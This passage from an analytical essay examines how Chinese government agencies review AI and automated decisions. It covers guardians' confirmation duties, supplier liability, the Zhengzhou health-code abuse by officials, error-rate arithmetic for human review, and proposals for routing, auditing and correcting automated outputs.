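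The word "guardian" comes from family law. Under China's Civil Code, a child's guardian must generally pay for harm the child does to others, although a court may reduce the amount if the guardian supervised the child properly. The bureau's statement, as the legislators reported it, includes no such reduction. The statement also cannot change the agency's liability to the citizen. If a guardian confirms a wrong document and it leads to an unlawful fine, the agency owes the refund and settles the guardian's responsibility internally.

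Guardians have one real power, which is to refuse to confirm an output. That is enough for a summary of a meeting they attended, but for a draft penalty decision they also need access to the interview record and time to compare the draft with it.

The department seems to hold the larger powers. In answering public comments on a draft about "intelligent robot employees", Futian's human resources bureau promised monitoring for abnormal behaviour and an emergency procedure that could stop the service or switch it to a safe mode. The department using the system would handle maintenance and upgrades and assess the system regularly, and the results would determine whether it kept the system. A guardian who keeps finding the same mistake can therefore reject it each time, but may need someone else's agreement to have it fixed or to stop using the tool.

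The newer version makes confirmation harder. Wei (2026) reported in *Futian unveils AI Intelligent Employee 2.0* that on 6 March 2026 Futian released AI agents for community-level service centres that can break down a task, schedule the steps and make decisions autonomously. They can also detect and correct their own errors. "Decisions" here may mean only choosing the next step in a task, which would fit the rule that AI employees don't decide cases alone. Even so, a guardian who sees only the finished result might miss a search the agent skipped or a record it changed.

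The agents' commissioned developer is an outside company, Shenzhen Aquaintelling Technology, according to China Daily's *Shenzhen's Futian district launches AI platform to advance government operational efficiency* (2026). Guardians are therefore responsible for a product that they did not write and that their department mostly did not write either.

### Recovering the loss from the supplier

An agency that wants money from its supplier generally has to show that the supplier broke the contract. This is difficult if the contract promised only an intelligent platform and specified no error rate.

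In October 2025, the Beijing Lawyers Association published an advisory guide to contracts for government AI projects, *政务领域人工智能技术合作合规指南* (2025). It recommends that contracts state the technical standards a model must meet and the consequences if it falls short. The guide is partly based on members' experience with an AI model for administrative review that the city's justice bureau was building.

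Its model contract favours suppliers more than this suggests. If the agency fails to organise the acceptance test, or raises no objection within a reasonable time afterwards, the work counts as accepted. A party in breach first gets written notice and a chance to fix the problem. The clause on events beyond the parties' control includes hacker attacks and computer viruses, although an agency might expect a competent supplier to guard against both. If the agency brings in a third company, it is responsible for that choice.

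The supplier must also deal at its own expense with any intellectual property infringement it causes. The model contract has no similar clause for citizens who receive wrong fines or refusals, so the agency would have to rely on the general breach clause.

Even if the supplier has clearly breached the contract, the agency may have lost very little. When it refunds 180,000 yuan to the factory, it gives back money it was never entitled to keep. Its own loss is the 1,800 yuan in interest, some staff time and perhaps legal costs. Similarly, when the insurance fund pays the courier the missing 400 yuan, it only pays what it already owed him. But if the tool had let through the 900 yuan of diabetes tablets, the fund would have lost 900 yuan. A supplier that worries only about contract claims therefore has more reason to prevent overpayments than wrongful refusals. An agency could change this by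 agreeing in advance on a fixed payment for each type of error.

The supplier can also argue that the agency contributed to the loss, since the supplier may have coded exactly the benchmark the agency gave it. If the agency did contribute, the Civil Code allows a court to reduce damages. The supplier can also argue that an official should have caught the mistake, because the 2025 guidelines limit large models to assisting officials. The supplier may be partly right, as may an official who blames the software.

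### Responsibility by actual participation

Su Wen (2024), in *政府自动化决策责任认定的法理逻辑与限度廓清*, finds that existing law has no clear standard for assigning responsibility for automated government decisions, makes it hard to identify the responsible party, and leaves the scope of responsibility and the amount of compensation uncertain. Su proposes assigning responsibility according to who actually participated and respecting what the parties agreed by contract. Su would also add regular evaluation of the systems, rights to an explanation and to refuse an automated decision, and a standard for assessing damage.

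In the case of the courier's missing 400 yuan, this would direct attention to the reviewer who approved the total. It would also direct attention to the supplier behind the faulty medical link, the bureau that left out the surgeon's notes and the designer of the screen, all of whom investigators would miss if they looked only at who signed.

It is harder to divide responsibility among the four participants than to identify them. The courier might have received his money if any one of them had acted differently, so there is no natural way to attribute, for example, 40 per cent of the mistake to the supplier and 10 per cent to the reviewer.

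Participation is also a poor measure of responsibility when someone had a duty to participate and didn't. An official who never opens a file has participated less than a colleague who reads it and makes an honest mistake, but deserves more blame. A ministry may also impose a system on the whole country without handling any individual case, so its share of each decision looks small although it controls them all. The test would have to account for people's duties and powers as well as their actions.

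Freedom of contract raises a different problem, because the courier signed no contract with the software company. An agency and its supplier can agree how to split a loss, but this cannot reduce what either owes him by law. He is also the least able to prove who participated, since the agency and the supplier hold the records. He is better off with a single defendant who owes him the whole amount. Su's test is more useful afterwards, when the agency decides whom to discipline and what to claim from the supplier.

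### The red codes in Zhengzhou

In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, issued their own decision as an output of the COVID-19 health code platform. Several rural banks in the province had stopped letting customers withdraw their savings. Depositors who had come to the city to get their money, or were planning to, found that their health codes had turned red, which marked them as an infection risk.

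The city's party discipline body opened an inquiry, as reported in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese disciplinary watchdog to investigate after bank protesters flagged as health risk*, and announced the results on 22 June. Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin had decided to misuse the codes, according to Caixin's *Local Officials Punished for Abusing China’s Health Code System* (2022). Feng was executive deputy secretary of the city party committee's politics and law commission, which oversees the police and courts. Zhang was an official in the city's epidemic-control authority.

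The discipline body counted 1,317 depositors with red codes. Of these, 446 had scanned a venue's code after arriving in Zhengzhou. The other 871 were outside the city and had scanned a Zhengzhou code that somebody had sent them, so a claim that they posed a health risk to Zhengzhou was obviously absurd.

Feng lost his party and government posts. Zhang Linlin received a serious party warning and a demotion, and three others received lighter penalties. Caixin identifies one of the five as an executive of a big data company, while Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* describes all five as officials. Wang's summary that only a few low-ranking officials were demoted slightly understates the punishment, since Feng was removed from his posts and was fairly senior in the city. But the inquiry attributed the decision to Feng and Zhang Linlin alone and named nobody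 above them.

The people who carried out the decision could not rely on the Civil Servant Law's protection for following orders, because marking healthy people as infectious to keep them away from a bank protest is obviously unlawful. The inquiry also shows Su's approach at its best, because looking for who actually took part leads from the person who changed the codes to the people who wanted them changed. Asking whether the software was accurate would not have helped, since, as far as the inquiry found, the system displayed what officials had set it to display.

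Punishing five people did not settle what the depositors were owed, and legal experts told Sixth Tone that the question of liability for the invasion of privacy remained open. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, an organisation that misuses someone's data must pay for the harm unless it can prove that it was not at fault, but it is unsettled whether a citizen can use this rule directly against a government body. The State Compensation Law covers unlawful restrictions on personal liberty, so a depositor whom officials held in quarantine would have a strong claim. It would be harder to argue that the law covers a depositor who could not board a train.

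Some depositors' codes turned red again within weeks. When Feng Hao called the city's hotline in July, an official confirmed that the authorities had received reports of this (*Health Codes of Depositors at Henan's Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again*, 2022). Depositors could not tell from their phones whether an official, a technical fault or a real infection risk had changed the colour this time.

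## Ways to combine the output with the official's judgement

Asking an official to check every platform output can make decisions less accurate. The official will catch some of the system's mistakes but will also change some outputs that were right. Because a good system is right far more often than it is wrong, the official may introduce more errors than they correct.

### When review makes decisions more accurate

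Let *e* be the system's error rate, *h* the share of its errors that a reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Review then changes the share of correct decisions by:

gain = *e* × *h* − (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose a platform handles 100,000 cases and gets 2 per cent of them wrong, producing 2,000 wrong outputs and 98,000 correct ones. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the errors removes 1,200. If the same reviewer also wrongly overrides 2 per cent of the correct outputs, that adds 1,960 errors, so the agency would have made fewer errors without the review.

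| What officials review | Correct outputs wrongly overridden | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| All 100,000 cases | 2% | 1,200 | 1,960 | 2,760 |
| All 100,000 cases | 0.5% | 1,200 | 490 | 1,290 |
| The 10,000 least certain cases | 2% | 720 | 176 | 1,456 |

The last row assumes that 1,200 (12 per cent) of the 10,000 least certain outputs are wrong. At that rate, a reviewer who wrongly overrides 2 per cent of correct outputs still does more good than harm. The same reviewer would do net harm in any group where fewer than about 3.2 per cent of the outputs were wrong.

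Carefully reviewing every case leaves the fewest errors but takes ten times as many reviews as checking only the uncertain ones. An agency that checks only the uncertain cases could spend some of the time it saves on reading them more carefully. If reviewers then caught 80 per cent of the errors in those cases, they would remove 960 instead of 720. But uncertain cases are often hard for people too, so reviewers could also catch a smaller share of the errors.

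The formula counts every error equally, although wrongly losing an allowance harms a widow more than overpaying by the same amount harms a fund. Reviewing everything in the table's second row would still be worthwhile if each error it removed did more than about 1.6 times as much harm as each error it added. The formula also assumes that a reviewer who rejects a wrong output replaces it with the right one, but an official who rejects an incorrect fine of 415,000 yuan may choose another wrong figure.

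An agency can't skip an examination that the Administrative Penalty Law requires just because officials introduce more errors than they correct, but it can organise the work so that they catch more errors and wrongly change fewer correct outputs.

Some evidence suggests that people and AI can do better together than apart. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran 24 matches of a question-answering game with 23 expert players and 16 AI agents. The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone. Players missed 3.9 per cent of their opportunities to use a correct suggestion, and wrong suggestions misled them 1.7 per cent of the time. These rates are low, but quiz questions have known answers, and the players were experts who had more freedom to choose when to use the AI than a reviewer with forty claims to finish.

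### Recording a view before the output appears

An official who has already seen the platform label a blood sugar test "unrelated" may find it hard to judge the test independently. The platform can avoid this by hiding its output until the official has read the file, entered a provisional result and noted how sure they are. The platform then shows its own result, and the official has to resolve any difference before signing.

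This protects mainly against automation bias. It also records what the official thought without help, which the agency needs in order to tell whether the platform improves decisions or merely speeds them up.

In the closest Chinese example, Nanjing's environment bureau compared the software's penalties with its officials' own. Liu Xing gives no figures on how often the two differed or which was right when they did.

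An official who decides the whole case first saves no time by using the platform. A quicker option is for the official to make only the judgement most likely to go wrong before seeing the output. An officer could answer "Can you see a phone?" before the camera's label appears. For the furniture factory, the official could list any reasons for leniency before the calculator shows a number, which would put the boiler's early shutdown into the file while it can still affect the result.

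People can also become attached to a first answer. Gor and colleagues found that confirmation bias was one reason players rejected good suggestions. An official who has typed "pay" may defend it for the same reason, so the platform should make the provisional result easy to change and not count the change as a mistake.

Recording how confident the official and the system each are helps an agency combine the system's output with the official's judgement. *Why not both?* (2023), a study of explanations and uncertainty in AI advice, found that people benefited from a model's help mainly when they were unsure and the model was confident. But when a confident official disagrees with a confident system, the agency should have someone re-examine the evidence.

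### Sending uncertain and serious cases to a person

When officials have time for only some of the cases, the usual plan is to let the system decide those where its confidence is high and send the rest to an official. This leaves officials more time for difficult cases, but it works only if the system is more likely to be correct when its confidence is higher.

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, studied systems in which one component writes an answer and another scores it, over several rounds. Simple rules that released an answer after consistently high scores either broke a 5 per cent limit on errors or let the system finish at most 1.30 per cent of the tasks. Cho and Sun instead have human experts judge a selection of outputs before the system goes into use. They use those judgements to choose the passing score and number of attempts that automate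 the most work while statistically keeping errors within the limit.

An agency could copy this procedure with old cases. It would still have to choose the limit, and 5 per cent is generous for government work. If the platform released 90,000 decisions, that limit would allow 4,500 wrong ones, more than twice the total in the example above. An average also doesn't show who is affected by the errors, and all of them could fall on diabetic couriers.

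Certainty is also a poor guide because a confident output can be wrong. Gor and colleagues found that when a player and the AI disagreed, the model's reported confidence was close to useless for telling which was right. A wrong database entry may also carry no sign of doubt, as when police records listed Wang Li as a drug user. Cases with serious consequences, such as cancelling a driving licence or refusing someone's living allowance, should therefore go to an official regardless of the score. Correcting the spelling of an address is not serious enough to require this.

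Liu Xing also borrows a way of dividing tasks between software and people from the American scholar Justin Bullock. Software suits tasks that are easy to analyse and rarely depart from the normal procedure, while people should keep tasks that are hard to analyse and often depart from it. This helps an agency choose which types of decision to automate, but it can miss an unusual case within a simple type. For example, the widow's allowance involves only an income limit and some addition, so an agency could automate it and overlook an applicant whose circumstances are unusual.

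Liu Xing proposes catching unusual cases by comparing each proposed penalty with those in similar decisions. A difference above a set amount would trigger a warning and require the agency to handle the case manually. This would catch a misplaced zero, but it would not have helped in Zhuhai, where the platform fined everyone 500 yuan, so every new fine matched the earlier ones.

### Reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing

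*Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) describes a plan at Nevada's unemployment benefits agency that creates extra work only for officials who disagree with the output. A language model reads the hearing transcript and documents and drafts a ruling on an appeal. A human referee who agrees with the draft signs and issues it. If the referee disagrees, the referee revises it and the agency investigates the discrepancy. The agency hoped to cut the work from three hours to five minutes, which would leave little time to read a transcript.

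A better form would require a short reason either way. The official would name the fact that decided the case, identify the document that proves it and answer the applicant's main objection. For the courier's claim, the official might write, "Surgeon's notes, page 3: blood sugar tests needed before anaesthetic. Pay." That would be hard to write without opening the surgeon's notes.

Writing a one-minute note for each of 100,000 cases would take almost 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. Officials under pressure will also paste "facts clear, evidence sufficient" into every file, or ask a language model to write the reasons for them. Requiring information on the form that the platform's output doesn't contain can make these shortcuts less useful, but it can't ensure that officials think about the case.

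Pasquale wants a person to work out the reasons in many cases. He argues that a language model only predicts words and does not engage with the situation of the person affected, and that the official has a duty to consider what people actually submitted. He cites an Australian case in which a minister relied on a summary of people's submissions, and the judges held that the minister needed to know what the submissions contained. The second argument seems stronger because it would still apply however much the model improved, since even an excellent summary may leave out the sentence that the applicant cared about most.

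He makes an exception for simple cases with low stakes, such as a video of a car running a red light. This exception would remove most of the 1,700 hours, since agencies could limit written reasons to refusals, large penalties and cases where someone objects.

### A second official

Chinese agencies already have legal staff review major enforcement decisions, so a second check is familiar. A second official can catch a tired colleague's oversight or make a favour harder to arrange, but can also add mistakes, so the details of how the check is designed matter.

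Suppose two officials independently review all 100,000 cases in the illustration, and each catches 60 per cent of the errors and wrongly overrides 2 per cent of the correct outputs.

| Rule | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either official can override | 1,680 | 3,881 | 4,201 |
| Both must agree to override | 720 | 39 | 1,319 |

Requiring two officials to agree before overriding the system gives much better results here, although the officials are no more skilled. It filters out careless overrides, because two people are unlikely to make one in the same case. But it leaves 1,280 of the system's original errors uncorrected and makes overriding harder for officials who may already be reluctant to do it.

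The officials' mistakes will rarely be this independent. If both look at the same unclear photograph, they may well make the same mistake. The second official should at least see the file before seeing the first one's conclusion, and should check some acceptances as well as the overrides. A second review doubles the work, so an agency would sensibly keep it for serious cases and for disagreements that the evidence does not settle.

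### Checking outputs that nobody questioned

An agency that examines only complaints and overrides will miss the errors that everyone accepted. It also needs to review a random sample of decisions, including those that officials approved and, where the law allows full automation, those that no official saw. An experienced reviewer can decide these cases again blind, as in the test suggested for the work-injury tool.

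Suppose officials review only the 10,000 least certain cases, and the other 90,000 contain 800 errors. A random sample of 1,000 of those 90,000 cases would include about nine errors and take 1 per cent of the work of a full review. Smaller samples can be falsely reassuring. If an auditor finds no errors in 300 cases, the true error rate could still be about 1 per cent, or 900 errors in 90,000.

How well officials catch errors is harder to measure than how often the system makes them. A sample of 1,000 cases from the whole caseload would contain only about 20 wrong outputs, too few to tell whether reviewers catch 40 per cent of them or 80 per cent. The agency could add test files with known mistakes, as long as it removes the files before they affect anyone. Acceptance rates are no substitute for this test. *Why not both?* also reports that people's own confidence affects how often they agree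 with a model or switch to its answer, which is a further reason to treat those rates with caution.

Liu Xing also wants audits by outsiders. He describes a public lottery for flats in Hangzhou in 2019 in which long runs of consecutive numbers won. Buyers suspected cheating, and the dispute ended only after a forensic institute examined the draw. An outside auditor is useful when people doubt the agency's honesty. Zhang Qingbo proposes that independent specialists regularly test the data and code, publish their reports and answer public comments. Neither proposal would reveal that an official approves the software's output without reading the file, and even good software makes rare mistakes, so an agency needs the sample of decisions as well.

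### Tracing an error to its source

When the reviewer pays the courier 400 yuan for the blood sugar tests, this helps only one person, because the tool still contains the faulty link between those tests and diabetes. Someone has to find out whether the mistake came from the data, a rule, the model or the reviewer's own reading, and correct it there.

The agency should next search for earlier claims in which the tool removed the same tests for patients who had surgery. If it found 300 claims with the same loss, it would owe 120,000 yuan. Most of those people would probably never have complained. Reopening old cases takes staff and money, so an agency has a reason not to look. A log that records the software version and the data behind each output makes the search much cheaper.

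A correction also has to reach every office that received the wrong information. Shi proposes that an official who replaces a machine's decision promptly enter the new one and send it to all the linked systems. The agencies that run those systems would have a duty to update their records. Under this rule, the police who cleared Wang Li would not have had to ask their superiors three times to remove the remaining entries. Shi would also limit how widely agencies share automated decisions, because a record is easier to correct when fewer databases hold it.

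### Three Chinese proposals for human control

Shi, Liu Xing and Zhang all want people to be able to interrupt an automated process, but they differ on which people.

| Who or what brings in a person | Shi | Liu Xing | Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person affected | By objecting to automated handling | On request, if they cannot manage the digital procedure | By objecting, asking for a hearing or, in important cases, refusing automation |
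| Officials | Whenever they think it necessary | When the agency suspects an unfair result | By checking a model's predictions against evidence |
| The system | When it breaks down | When a result departs too far from similar cases | By switching automatically when someone requests a hearing |

Shi's proposal gives frontline officials the most power. Forms would include an "other" option with a free-text field, where an officer could record the injured passenger or the nursing home. Local staff could change entries themselves instead of asking a ministry, and a human decision would override a conflicting machine decision. Shi also argues that officials who use a system must still investigate facts it has not recorded.

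Giving the human decision priority would have helped the officers who knew the software was wrong, but it would also protect careless or corrupt overrides. Shi proposes keeping logs and having officials report their decisions to the next level up afterwards. This seems a reasonable trade-off, provided the superiors read the reports and do not treat every override as suspicious.

Liu Xing proposes doing more work before the system goes into use. Frontline officials would work with the programmers to translate the benchmark into code, and the agency would test the result on realistic cases. An inspector who has come across a factory that supplies heat to its neighbours could mention it before the system's data fields are final. Liu Xing hopes this will reduce the number of exceptional cases but accepts that it cannot eliminate them.

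Zhang worries that predictions will be treated as facts. If a model predicts that a benefit claimant is likely to be cheating, that may justify asking questions, but an official must still find evidence that this particular person has cheated. Zhang also proposes keeping a tamper-proof record of each automated step, partly to help officials explain a decision and partly to discourage them from following the system blindly.

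The right to refuse belongs to the person affected, and Zhang does not give officials a similar right to avoid using the software. He also does not want a human check at every step, because each one takes time. He would rather prevent errors before a decision, through rules, tests and organisation, than rely on courts to repair the damage. Shi also values prevention but keeps the courts as the final human check. He would let people sue the agency that designed or runs a faulty system, and let courts change automated decisions directly in more kinds of cases.

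All three proposals rest on legal argument and individual cases. None comes with a trial showing how many wrong decisions it would prevent or how much longer officials would take to decide.

### What existing rules and standards contain

Some parts of these proposals already appear in official documents. Under 2014 guidance from the Ministry of Public Security's traffic bureau, if the whole network that supervises car inspections fails, inspection stations work independently and issue their reports by hand. This is Shi's breakdown rule, although it does not help when the software works but gives the wrong answer. A 2017 State Council technical guide for online government services called for monitoring unusual uses of discretion, such as abnormal fees, which resembles Liu Xing's warnings. Futian has a local rule on human review, which requires a guardian to confirm each output.

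The Zhejiang Professional Managers Association's (2026) draft standard *人工智能赋能公共服务智能化应用指南*, a guide to AI in public services, requires human supervision of approvals, enforcement support and findings of risk. AI may not make the final decision alone in these cases. The draft recommends training supervisors to judge and correct outputs, and it requires a way for people to dispute an algorithm's decision and have someone re-examine it.

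The association has released this draft standard for comment and left the dates of issue and entry into force blank. Even a finished standard of this kind is normally voluntary. The draft gives little detail on how supervision should work, so officials might comply by simply confirming the output. Its measures of success include processing time, complaints and the model's accuracy, but not the share of errors that reviewers catch or the number of correct outputs they wrongly change.

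It also requires operators to keep monitoring logs for at least a year. That may be too short, because someone who never learned of a decision can sometimes sue up to five years after the agency made it.

### Does review at the end come too late?

By the time an official sees an output, other people have chosen what the system measures, which data it uses and which errors matter most. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) argues that checking the result cannot make up for those choices, and he calls the belief that it can the "oversight fallacy". In his hypothetical city, a platform moves investment towards successful neighbourhoods and sends more police to places with more recorded incidents. The extra patrols record more incidents, which seem to justify sending still more police. Each step looks reasonable to the person who approves it, but that person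 cannot see the pattern.

Liu Xing makes a related point about China, where he describes discretion shifting to an earlier stage, when the code is written. An official who reviews the furniture factory's fine can check its score but cannot decide in that one case that the weight given to earlier violations across the region is too high.

The objection is right about choices that affect every case, and agencies should make those choices openly before a system goes into use. They should publish the weights, test the data and decide how many wrongful refusals they will accept to prevent one overpayment. Santoro calls such limits "guardrails". They include rules on what a system may optimise, what data it may use, when it may act alone and when someone must retrain it or shut it down.

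But one of his guardrails is a threshold that sends cases to a human reviewer, so his solution still needs someone who can decide those cases competently. Many of his examples also concern traffic, budgets and police patrols across a city, which are closer to policy decisions. An administrative decision concerns one person or firm, and some of the important facts may not exist yet when the designers build the system. For example, nobody drafting the emissions table could have known that a particular boiler would heat a nursing home on a freezing night.

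An official who discovers such a fact can also help correct the design, much as the Yangtze River Delta draft would add repeated departures to its tables. This works only if someone collects officials' reasons for departing from the output and has the power to act on them.

### One refused allowance from application to decision

The widow's allowance application illustrates how these designs could fit together, though no particular Chinese agency works this way. The system adds her 600-yuan pension to the 500 yuan from her brother, finds that the total exceeds the 900-yuan limit and proposes refusing the application.

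The AI system has read both figures correctly and reports high certainty. The agency still sends every proposed refusal to an official, because an applicant may have nothing else to live on. The official first sees the application and bank records without the proposed result, and enters "pension 600, transfers from brother unclear, not sure".

The platform then shows its calculation. The official sees that the case depends on the 500 yuan and telephones the widow, who says that her brother is repaying a loan. She sends a bank record showing that she transferred 12,000 yuan to him before the monthly payments began. The official changes her income to 600 yuan, writes that the monthly transfers repay the loan shown in the bank record and are not income, and grants the allowance. The system keeps the original output, the change and the reason.

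The agency's data team then looks for other refusals in which regular transfers from a relative pushed someone over the limit. Suppose it finds 40. Officials contact those applicants and find that nine were also receiving loan repayments, so the agency reopens their cases and pays what it owes them. It also adds a question to the form about the purpose of regular transfers, and corrects the income figure in any other database that received it.

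If the agency handled 5,000 proposed refusals a year and an official spent 20 minutes reviewing each one, the reviews would take about 1,670 hours. That is close to one full-time post, not counting the second checks and the search for earlier errors.

The outcome would be different if the widow had said that her brother was simply supporting her and the allowance rules counted such support as income. The official would then accept the system's result, identify the rule and the payments that justified it, and pass the file to a colleague for a second check. The agency would send the widow a notice that listed the 600 and 500 yuan separately and named an official she could contact if either figure was wrong.
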